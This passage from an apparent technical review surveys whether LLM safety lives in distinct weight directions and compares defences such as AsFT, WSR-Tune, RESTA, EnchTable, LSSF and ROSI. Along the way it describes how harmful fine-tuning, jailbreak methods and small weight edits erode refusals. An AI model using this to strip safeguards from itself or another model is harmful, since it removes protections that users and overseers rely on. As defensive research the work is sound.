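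| MOSE | column lengths and angles | 5,000 | 10 |

Most of these figures show where a test ended rather than where the model collapsed. Batching also matters because 10,000 edits in batches of 100 change the weights only 100 times.

### Matching the length of the updates

Cai and Cao ran the most direct test of whether a smaller update is enough. They shortened MEMIT's updates in four other ways until the total update was about as long as O-Edit+'s. The table shows the results after 1,500 edits to Mistral-7B. The score averages success on the edited facts, on paraphrases and on unrelated facts:

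| Version of MEMIT | Norm of total update | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 681 | 0.10 |
| Fewer steps in the search for v | 355 | 0.12 |
| Random entries set to zero | 367 | 0.13 |
| Random directions removed | 366 | 0.11 |
| Every update multiplied by a constant below 1 | 359 | 0.12 |
| O-Edit+ | 361 | 0.52 |

Of the five versions, whose updates were nearly equal in length, only O-Edit+, which chose its directions carefully, worked. It scored 0.53 on unrelated facts, while the other four scored between 0.04 and 0.09. Interference between edits and with other knowledge therefore seems to depend mainly on direction. The results for NAS also support this. It kept 98 percent of edits on Llama3-8B after the full CounterFact sequence, but specificity fell from 89.8 to 60.4.

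Shortening the updates still helped earlier in the sequence. After 500 edits, the four shortened versions of MEMIT scored between 0.36 and 0.42, compared with 0.32 for unchanged MEMIT and 0.65 for O-Edit+. Shortening an update also weakens the edit, which may hide part of the benefit.

Growing weights probably contribute to the sudden collapse after many normal-sized edits, since NAS delays the collapse and the feedback loop explains why it is so abrupt. But NAS also changes the direction of the updates, and AlphaEdit's projection also slows weight growth, so neither result separates the effect of direction from that of magnitude.

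## Whether safety occupies its own directions in weight space

AlphaEdit protects old facts by keeping each update out of the directions those facts use. Developers would like to protect safe behaviour in the same way, because fine-tuning a chat model often weakens its refusals even when the training data is harmless. Protecting safe behaviour would be fairly easy if safety had its own directions.

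The hypothesis is that weight space contains a small subspace that carries safe behaviour and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, give two conditions for it. Updates that affect safety should lie mostly inside the subspace, and updates for unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it. A developer could then remove the part of each new update that falls inside the subspace and lose almost none of what the model had learned. The hypothesis makes four predictions:

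- Harmful training should put a larger share of its update into the safety directions than useful training does.
- If an update comes from a mixture of harmful and useful training, removing the safety directions from it should reduce harm more than usefulness.
- Safety training and harmful training should change more of the same directions as each other than as maths training.
- The weight change that makes a medical model safe should resemble the one that makes a legal model safe.

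Published defences use safety directions in opposite ways. According to Ponkshe and colleagues, SaLoRA keeps updates perpendicular to existing safety features, while Safe LoRA projects updates onto the difference between an aligned model (one trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests) and its unaligned base. Applied to the same subspace, SaLoRA's rule would remove the part of the update that Safe LoRA's rule keeps. Both could still reduce harm, if only because both make the update smaller.

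### Moving along the aligned-minus-unaligned difference

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, define the alignment direction as

d = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

They also fine-tuned aligned models on harmful examples to find a harmful direction. They then measured how far they could move the aligned weights in each direction before the model became unsafe:

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
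| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful direction was nearly perpendicular to d, with an average cosine of 0.0006. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in the alignment direction and steep on the other sides.

The perpendicular direction in the table came from training on harmful data, so the measurements don't show that perpendicular moves are dangerous in general. A random direction is also almost exactly perpendicular to d, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Peng and colleagues in which moderate random moves left safety intact.

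The small cosine, 0.0006, is weak evidence too. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to d, because random directions give 0.0085 in their comparison. But 0.0085 is typical of random vectors with about ten thousand entries. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 17 million entries, and the typical cosine between random vectors of that size is about 0.0002, so 0.0006 isn't unusually small. Their table also gives no cosine for harmless fine-tuning, which may be just as close to perpendicular. If d were simply the safety direction, harmful training should move the weights back along it, giving a clearly negative cosine.

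The defence itself adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ‖Δ⊥‖²

Here Δ⊥ is the part of the update perpendicular to d, and λ is the strength of the penalty, usually 1. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, using 1,000 examples per task, 10 percent of them harmful. The share of unsafe answers averaged 35.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.5 percent with Safe LoRA and 6.9 percent with AsFT. AsFT also had the highest average task score, 65.6, compared with 63.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

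A simpler explanation for the fall in harm is that the penalty keeps the update small. If d is one long vector and an update has a cosine of 0.0006 with it, Δ⊥ contains all but 0.00004 percent of the update's squared length. Penalising Δ⊥ is then practically the same as penalising the whole update. (The formula could also mean that an update may use any combination of d's columns. But for a square matrix of full rank, that permits every update and the penalty vanishes.)

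As a control, Yang and colleagues instead penalised the part of the update along d, and harm stayed high. So little of the update lies along d that the penalty probably had almost nothing to reduce, so this result is weak evidence that direction matters.

Another of their experiments is more persuasive. It tests a method for developers who don't have the unaligned model, which uses harmful data to find harmful directions, then guides training towards directions perpendicular to them. On a news-classification task, this lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 14.8 to 9.0 percent without reducing accuracy. If the method restricts only a few harmful directions, the rest of the update can still grow, so a smaller update is less likely to explain the drop. But the result requires only that training on this kind of harmful data moves the weights in a fairly consistent way, not that safety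 has its own subspace.

### Looking for safety in different coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety looks scattered because researchers search for it in individual weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, first changes the coordinates. For each weight matrix W, they run harmful requests with refusals through the model and collect the vectors that enter W. The singular vectors of this collection form an orthogonal matrix U, with the directions that these inputs use most strongly first. They then write

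W̃ = WU

Column j of W̃ is the matrix's output for the j-th of these input directions. The model is unchanged, because W = W̃Uᵀ. Finally, they measure how sensitive the loss on the refusals is to each entry of W̃, freeze the most sensitive 10 percent, and fine-tune the rest.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on GSM8K. Attack success is the average over plain harmful requests and three automated jailbreak methods, which rewrite requests to get past refusals.

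| Training method | Attack success (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Full, freezing sensitive weights in the original coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Full, freezing in the new coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 6.9 | 39.0 |
| LoRA | 25.9 | 36.2 |
| LoRA, freezing in the new coordinates | 7.4 | 33.5 |
| LoRA with AsFT | 5.3 | 19.7 |

Freezing sensitive weights in the original coordinates achieved 84 percent of WSR-Tune's reduction in attack success. Using the new coordinates lowered attack success by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The difference in attack success may be partly noise. In one control, Kim and colleagues reordered each matrix's outputs and flipped some of their signs. This shouldn't affect which entries the method freezes or how the others train, yet attack success rose from 6.9 to 8.4 percent.

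The new coordinates made a much bigger difference in another experiment, on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B model. Attack success was 53.8 percent after unrestricted fine-tuning, 34.0 percent after freezing 10 percent of the original weights, 18.4 percent after freezing half of them, and 14.7 percent with WSR-Tune. Kim and colleagues give no task accuracy with these figures, so it is hard to tell whether WSR-Tune protected safety more selectively or just allowed less learning.

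Kim and colleagues also tested separation directly, using safety and maths examples that weren't used to choose the coordinates. The frozen coordinates accounted for 53.0 percent of the squared length of the inputs from safety examples and 35.9 percent from maths examples. In the original coordinates, the shares were 32.1 and 28.7 percent. The new coordinates are more specific to safety, but if safety had its own directions, the share for maths would be close to zero. They say the result doesn't imply complete separation.

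AsFT had the lowest attack success in their comparison, but its maths accuracy was 19.7 percent. Ponkshe and colleagues measured 20 percent for the Llama-2 chat model before any maths training, so AsFT may have prevented nearly all of the learning, although the teams may have prompted the model differently. A penalty on the size of the update would be expected to have this effect. But on news classification, AsFT's accuracy was only 1.3 points below plain LoRA's, and on Qwen-2.5-7B, which is already good at maths before fine-tuning, AsFT did better than full fine-tuning.

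### Keeping and removing the strongest alignment directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the first three predictions on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They computed the difference between each aligned model and its base, then took the singular value decomposition of each matrix in it. The first k singular vectors on the output side, as the columns of a matrix U_k, define the candidate safety subspace. For a later fine-tuning update Δ, they compute

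PΔ, where P = U_kU_kᵀ

and call ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖² the share of energy that the projection keeps. Subtracting PΔ from Δ removes the subspace instead. They used two controls, one with k singular vectors picked at random from the same decomposition and the other with the top k from a random matrix.

They trained the aligned models separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies. The alignment directions kept the same share of energy as either control, and the share was the same for maths and harmful training. This contradicts the first prediction.

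However, equal shares of energy had unequal effects. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B with half of the directions kept. The harm score is GPT-4o-mini's average rating of the model's answers to harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Accuracy after maths training (%) | Harm after harmful training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 1.74 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 26 | 2.61 |
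| Random half of the alignment directions | 25 | 2.09 |
| Half of the directions from a random matrix | 25 | 2.15 |
| All | 30 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest alignment directions are ones in which any update has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. They describe the two effects as equal, but their figures for this model suggest that, relative to the controls, the directions increase harm more than they improve maths. The strongest half gave 60 percent of the full gain in maths, compared with 50 percent for the controls, and 52 percent of the full increase in harm, compared with 21 to 25 percent for the controls. The pattern is similar in the two smaller Qwen models but not clear in the other two. The scores are rounded, and accuracy may not respond to an update in the same way as a harm rating, so this is only a hint of partial separation. It is also the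 opposite of what Safe LoRA needs, because keeping the part of a harmful update that lies in the alignment directions made the model more harmful than keeping an equally large random part.

To test the second prediction, they trained on a mixture of 80 percent maths and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the strongest alignment directions from the update. Harm and maths accuracy fell together. Maths accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harm fell at about the same rate, so removing random directions worked better.

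The third test compares whole subspaces. For each of two updates, Ponkshe and colleagues take the fewest singular vectors that contain a chosen share of the energy. If these vectors are the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²/min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies entirely within the larger. For two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, while two random planes in 100 dimensions average 0.02. The measure ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1.

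Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. But the largest overlap was between maths and harmful training, and the overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model. This could partly be because the maths and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same short training recipe, whereas the models' developers had produced the alignment update. That explanation works less well for a second set of models, which Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, because the largest overlap there was between maths and safety training.

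The results held with a different method of safety training, and no single layer separated safety from maths. In two Qwen models, projection barely changed general knowledge scores or refusals of harmless requests, so a general decline or blanket refusal can't easily explain the changes in harm.

### Comparing safety corrections across domains

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) tested the fourth prediction in *You Snooze, You Lose*, using pairs of LoRA adapters. For each of eight domains, including medicine, law and chemistry, they trained one adapter on domain data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the safety correction for that domain. They compared the products BA rather than the factors B and A, because different factors can give the same product. The base models had no refusal training, so these corrections add refusals rather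 than restore them.

On Qwen2.5-7B, corrections for different domains had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between unsafe adapters and their safe counterparts. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single fixed direction can make every adapter safe.

A cosine of 0.028 is small, but unrelated matrices with millions of entries would typically have a cosine below 0.001. If each correction consisted of one shared vector and an unrelated remainder, the shared vector would be about 17 percent as long as the whole correction and make up 2.8 percent of its squared length. Safety training also raised the average cosine between adapters from different domains from 0.034 to 0.085, which again suggests a small shared part.

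The cosine of 0.207 compares two adapters rather than two corrections, so it is a poor baseline. It still shows how much two adapters can differ after training on the same domain data. If they are equally long, the difference between them is 1.26 times as long as either, so the "safety correction" probably contains much that is unrelated to safety. A better baseline would be the cosine between two corrections for the same domain from separate training runs, which Arazzi and colleagues don't report.

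They then trained several neural networks to turn unsafe adapters into safe ones, in a method called NeWTral. Two of these networks allow a rare comparison of direction and magnitude for safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, they changed adapters by similar amounts, 0.25 and 0.23 times the length of the true correction. The changes had cosines of 0.07 and 0.10 with the true correction, and the resulting answers were equally similar to the original expert's. Across four models, the average attack success rate was 25.3 percent with the higher-cosine network and 51.5 percent with the other.

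Across 16 combinations of model and network, a higher cosine correlated with lower attack success (−0.51), and the correlation barely changed after controlling for the length of the weight change. Length had no significant relationship with attack success after controlling for cosine. Higher cosine and greater length were associated with similar losses of domain knowledge. The sample is small and covers only four models, and longer changes also tended to have higher cosines, which makes the effects of length and cosine harder to separate.

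One network did learn something like a universal solution. It turned adapters from different domains into nearly the same adapter, with an average cosine similarity of 0.909, and lowered attack success to 16.0 percent on the four models. But the models' answers lost about half their similarity to the domain expert's. The final version of NeWTral mixes this network with a gentler one, in proportions that vary by matrix. It reduced average attack success from about 70 to 13 percent across seven models and kept 88 percent of domain knowledge by the paper's measure. It worked less well on 14 adapters from a public website, where the share of harmful answers fell from 49 to 35 percent.

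### One activation direction, many weight directions

Safety looks much simpler in activations. Arazzi and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts, a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. After NeWTral changed an adapter, activations moved 36.7 units along this direction for harmful prompts, 17.1 for harmful prompts with their words in reverse order, and 6.1 for harmless questions about the domain. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that the effect on behaviour is close to one-dimensional, although they measured movement only along this direction.

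Some researchers use "safety subspace" for directions of this kind. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), for instance, computes one for each layer from activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A subspace of activations can exist without a matching subspace of weights, because many weight changes produce the same activation change. Suppose a refusal requires a layer to add the vector c to its output for the input x. The smallest update that does this is

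Δ = cxᵀ/‖x‖²

and one can add any matrix N with Nx = 0 without changing the result for x. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that leaves 4,096 × 4,095 dimensions of choice.

Even the smallest updates that add the same vector c to the output can be orthogonal to each other. Let c = (0, 1), and suppose a harmful medical request gives the input (1, 0) and a harmful legal request gives (0, 1). The medical update has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the legal update has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each adds c to the output for its own request, but their cosine is zero because they act on different inputs. Updates to different layers can also add the same vector to the model's running sum while changing different matrices.

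This could explain Arazzi and colleagues' result, but they didn't test it. If the explanation is right, corrections for different domains should be much more similar in their output directions than in their input directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked at activations and found no separate safety subspace. Activations for maths prompts and harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more than activations for two sets of harmful prompts did. This doesn't rule out a refusal direction, because their measure compares the directions in which activations are strongest, and these may mostly reflect topic and wording. They accept that activation directions can control refusal in a particular model, but they don't accept that this means safety has its own stable subspace.

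A small weight edit can weaken refusal in open-weight models, but this doesn't show that safety is stored in the edited weights. Similarly, a successful ROME edit doesn't show where the model stored a fact.

### How far the results conflict

The four main studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different things:

| Study | Candidate for safety | What it compares or restricts | Measure of harm |
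| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | one weight difference | the whole update | share of answers that a moderation model judges unsafe |
| Kim and colleagues | inputs from refusal examples | what the update reads | share of answers that don't open with a refusal |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | strongest pieces of a weight difference | what the update writes | rating from 1 to 5 |
| Arazzi and colleagues | a separate difference for each domain | the whole update | two classifiers and a search for refusal phrases |

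A subspace built from a single weight difference has many more dimensions than the difference itself, which has only one. Keeping 1 percent of the output directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix leaves about 40, but each can be combined with any of the 4,096 input dimensions, so the update still has 40 × 4,096, or about 164,000, dimensions. Moving exactly along the alignment difference could therefore be safe even if most updates in the surrounding subspace are not. That would be of little use for fine-tuning, because a new task is unlikely to need exactly that change.

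Ponkshe and colleagues' projections restrict what an update adds to a layer's output, but not which inputs the update responds to. Their results therefore don't show whether safety is easier to separate by input, where Kim and colleagues found partial separation.

Different measures of harm can give very different results on the same answers. For unsafe Mistral-7B adapters, Arazzi and colleagues report attack success of 54 percent with one classifier, 74 percent with another and 92 percent when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The last measure counts an irrelevant answer to a harmful request as unsafe, but the classifiers may not. Kim and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a language model as judge and report that WSR-Tune still had a favourable balance of safety and accuracy.

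The size of the update is the more serious problem. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture of maths and harmful data, its harm score rose from 1.74 to 3.08. Removing a random half of the directions lowered the score to 2.15, which undid about 70 percent of the increase and kept half of the gain in maths. A defence that only shrinks the update can therefore look as if it removes the harmful part specifically. To rule this out for AsFT, one would have to scale an ordinary fine-tuning update down to the length of AsFT's and compare the two models on harm and accuracy.

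## Restoring or strengthening safety by adding a weight vector

A developer may be able to repair a model that fine-tuning has made less safe, even if no directions in weight space are specific to safety. The usual method is to estimate a safety vector, multiply it by a scaling coefficient λ, and add it to the fine-tuned weights. This doesn't require retraining the model, and the same vector can be used on many models with the same architecture.

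### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed an early version called RESTA. They assume that fine-tuning adds a useful task update τ to a safe model, but also moves the model some distance c backwards along a safety vector δ:

θ_tuned = θ_safe + τ − cδ

The repair adds the vector back:

θ_new = θ_tuned + λδ

If λ equals c, only the useful update remains. Since c is unknown, they used λ = 0.5 for every task.

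To estimate δ, they trained the safe model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the resulting weights from the safe model's weights. The difference between the aligned model and its unaligned base would also contain the effects of training for helpfulness, so they didn't use it.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on maths. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers on two sets of harmful questions, with GPT-4 as judge:

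| Fine-tuning | Questions | Original model | Fine-tuned | With RESTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | CatQA | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
| LoRA | HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Full | CatQA | 2.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| Full | HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 10.6 | 1.5 |

RESTA cost the LoRA models an average of 0.8 points on their tasks and the fully fine-tuned models almost nothing.

CatQA is a biased test because the 100 questions used to derive δ came from it. HarmfulQA covers other topics, and harm fell by at least as large a proportion there, so δ did more than suppress answers to familiar questions. δ worked less well in other languages. With LoRA, harm fell from 53.6 to 27.4 percent on a Vietnamese translation of CatQA and from 55.1 to 37.8 percent on a Chinese one.

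Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't check whether the fine-tuning update contained a −cδ term. The repair works without one as long as moving the fine-tuned weights along δ increases refusals.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, do without a safety vector and average the two models:

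θ_new = (1 − λ)θ_safe + λθ_tuned = θ_safe + λ(θ_tuned − θ_safe)

Shrinking the fine-tuning update to a fraction λ of its length preserves its direction, which tests the effect of changing magnitude alone.

They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on four tasks. These are some of the results, with harm measured on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests:

| Model and task | Harm, original (%) | Harm, fine-tuned | Harm, averaged | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, averaged |
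| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, medical advice | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 9.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 93.7 | 94.9 |

Averaging removed much of the added harm and slightly improved these task scores, though some categories of harm didn't benefit.

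Ponkshe and colleagues showed with random projections that shrinking an update can reduce harm faster than it reduces task performance. A safety vector should therefore have to outperform simple averaging, but RESTA's original tests don't include that comparison.

### EnchTable

Averaging can't help if the model was never safe. *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed to also work on models fine-tuned from an unaligned base.

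Like RESTA, EnchTable trains an aligned model on harmful answers and subtracts the result. But it trains the model in linear form, the technique that had reduced interference between task vectors in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments. It then sets the vector's length relative to that of the fine-tuning update Δ:

λ = β‖Δ‖/‖δ‖

with β usually 0.1. Finally, it multiplies each layer's part of the vector by e^(−s), where

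s = ‖(UᵀU − I)Σ(VᵀV − I)‖₁

U and V hold the strongest output and input singular vectors of both updates, side by side, and Σ holds their singular values. The norm is the sum of absolute entries. If the two updates have perpendicular output directions or perpendicular input directions, s is zero and the layer gets the full vector, whereas more overlap makes the edit weaker.

The table gives results for the version that edits only attention layers, along with Wu and colleagues' own runs of RESTA. All figures are percentages.

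| Fine-tuned model | Harm, no edit | Harm, RESTA | Harm, EnchTable | Task, no edit | Task, RESTA | Task, EnchTable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, medicine | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
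| Mistral-7B, code | 64.8 | 64.5 | 15.0 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.6 |

With β = 0.1, EnchTable adds a vector at most a tenth as long as the fine-tuning update. This can shorten the update by at most 10 percent, which is too little to explain EnchTable's results.

Two variations on the code model suggest that the vector's direction matters a lot. When Wu and colleagues made the vector by ordinary fine-tuning and scaled it by the same rule, harm was 63.7 percent instead of 2.9, and the task score was also lower. When they started from the unaligned base model instead of the aligned one, harm was 72.7 percent. A base model has little safety for harmful training to remove, so that vector presumably contained little safety. The vectors' lengths weren't matched exactly, because the scaling factor e^(−s) depends on the vector.

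### LSSF

Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion, or LSSF, starts from a vector like RESTA's and keeps only some of its output directions. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, run 128 harmful requests with refusals through the safe model and collect each layer's outputs. The strongest singular vectors of these outputs form the columns of a matrix U, and the repair is

θ_new = θ_tuned + λUUᵀδ

A rule based on entropy sets how many directions to keep in each layer. If σᵢ are the singular values of the outputs and pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), direction i contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy. The method keeps directions in order of strength, starting with the strongest, until their contributions exceed a chosen share η of the total. It can also give the strongest directions extra weight.

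Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On a task of sorting questions by topic, the results were:

| Model | Version | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench (%) | Harmful requests refused, CatQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RESTA, λ = 1 | 63 | 94 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LSSF | 68 | 100 | 99 |
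| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 63 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RESTA, λ = 1 | 25 | 33 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LSSF | 64 | 100 | 99 |

On a medical task with full fine-tuning, LSSF cost both models 2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers.

This test was favourable to the method because the harmful examples used to make δ came from the same dataset as those that Zhou and colleagues mixed into the fine-tuning data. Subtracting the effect of one sample from a dataset should partly undo the effect of another.

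Zhou and colleagues conclude that the safety directions are separate from general abilities. They tested this better on an undamaged Llama-3.1-8B. Training it on a jailbreak dataset raised AdvBench refusals from 87 to 98 percent but cut its score on an instruction-following test from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the projected part of that update gave the same 98 percent and an instruction-following score of 81.9. The projection therefore removed something damaging. But it also shortened the update, and they didn't try projecting onto the same number of random directions, a control that did about as well or better in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments.

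### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI, gets its direction from activations. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, average a model's activations over 50 harmful requests and over 50 harmless ones, take the difference and scale it to length one. Call this vector u. They then change every matrix that writes to the model's running sum:

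W′ = W + αuw̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of W's rows. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄·x)u to the output.

The number w̄·x is the average entry of the old output Wx. The edit pushes towards refusal when that average is positive and away from it when the average is negative, whether or not the request is harmful. If the model still answers harmless requests, this is presumably because they start much further from a refusal.

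The table shows the percentage of harmful CatQA requests refused and of ordinary instructions answered:

| Model | Harmful refused, before | After | Harmless answered, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.4 |
| Dolphin Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
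| Dolphin Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

General test scores mostly changed by less than a point, and the largest drop was 4.4 points. The Dolphin models are "uncensored", meaning their developers trained them not to refuse. Abu Shairah and colleagues had to prompt these models to refuse harmful requests before they could find a refusal direction u. When they computed u without this prompt, the edit lowered refusals in three of the four Dolphin models.

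ROSI did little to restore safety after fine-tuning. LoRA training on ordinary instructions lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 99.8 to 82.7 percent, and applying ROSI afterwards raised it only to 85.5 percent. Applying ROSI before the same training kept the rate at 98.6 percent. Low-rank extrapolation is also applied before fine-tuning to strengthen safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) instead proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

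ROSI can also work with a direction taken from another model. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap their directions. On one set of jailbreaks, the 14B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 81.2 percent to 43.9 percent with its own direction and to 34.5 percent with the 32B model's. This is hard to explain because two separately trained networks have no obvious reason to represent refusal along the same coordinates. Either these models are more alike than one would expect, or the edit works with many different directions. The failures on the Dolphin models show that not every direction works, but a test with random directions would be more informative.

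### Choosing the strength

The same λ can produce edits of very different magnitudes, because the length of δ depends on how long and how fast the developer trained the harmful model. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' curve for a model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, task performance stayed nearly constant up to λ = 1, while safety rose to the original model's level. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, RESTA with λ = 1 lowered accuracy by 5 points for Qwen and 38 points for Llama.

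A safety vector can also be too short to have an effect. When Wu and colleagues added EnchTable's vector to the code model without scaling it, the task scores didn't change and harm stayed at 80.6 percent. They present scaling as a way to keep the safety vector from being too long, but here it must have made the vector longer. Their RESTA run on Mistral shows the same signs of too small an edit.

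Setting the vector's length relative to the fine-tuning update makes it easier to use the same strength across models. A β of 0.1 worked on Llama and Qwen, and less completely on Mistral. But the safe range was narrow. On the code model, harm fell until β reached about 0.12 and then rose again, and it was lower than the official Llama-3 chat model's only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14. The task score fell as β increased, so adding too much of the vector can make the model both less useful and more harmful.

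With LSSF, giving the strongest directions more weight can partly substitute for keeping more directions. When Zhou and colleagues kept too few directions for a complete repair, giving the strongest ones about 2.5 times the usual weight brought refusals close to the safe model's level. This weight enters their formula twice, so it multiplies the strongest part of the vector by about six. Keeping more directions at the usual weight had much the same effect, and both changes reduced task performance only slightly.

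Farn and colleagues chose λ using only task performance on held-out data. This avoids the need for safety data but does not prevent a harmful choice. On the Llama medical task, ordinary averaging left 4.1 percent harmful answers, while SLERP, which moves between the two sets of weights along an arc, left 24.3 percent. For weights this close together, the arc and the straight line are almost the same, so the gap probably comes from using a different λ for each method. In that case, selecting for a tiny gain in task score raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points.

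The published curves show harmful answers and task scores, but not needless refusals. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on AdvBench. High task scores show that a model doesn't refuse everything, but it can sort questions by topic well and still refuse a harmless question about medicines or locks. ROSI's test of harmless instructions is more direct, though it uses ordinary requests rather than ones that merely sound dangerous. Even so, the smallest Qwen model stopped answering about 7 percent of them. Abu Shairah and colleagues report no results for different values of α, so it is unclear whether a weaker edit would have avoided this.

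### Brief retraining

Another option is to train the damaged model a little more. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example, a harmful request paired with a refusal, can be enough to restore safe behaviour. The paper's explanation is that the gradient from safety examples has low rank, so different examples push the weights in almost the same direction. The gradient from one example closely resembled the average gradient over many.

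Low rank is weak evidence for this explanation, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token. An example with 100 tokens therefore gives a gradient of rank at most 100, whatever the example's subject, even for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The similarity between gradients is more informative, but it could also arise because refusals tend to use similar words. A comparison with equally short and repetitive examples on another subject would help separate the effect of safety from that of wording.

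Retraining has an advantage over adding a fixed safety vector in setting the size of the weight change. The training gradient shrinks as the target refusal becomes more likely, whereas the vector has the same length however much repair the model needs. The developer still has to choose a learning rate and a number of steps for retraining.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, compute a correction from the fine-tuned model itself:

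Δ = H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient that increases the loss on harmful text, and H describes how sharply the loss on useful text curves in each direction. Suppose g is (1, 1) and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the useful loss curves ten times as sharply along the first axis. The correction is then (0.1, 1), which is mostly along the second axis, where useful behaviour is less sensitive. The full H is far too large to compute, so the method approximates it for the LoRA weights only. It limits the length of the step separately.

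They fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 general instructions and responses, and measured harm on AdvBench:

| Model | Harm, fine-tuned (%) | Harm, restored | Loss on Dolly, fine-tuned | Loss, restored | Maths, original (%) | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 76.4 | 60.2 | 75.1 |
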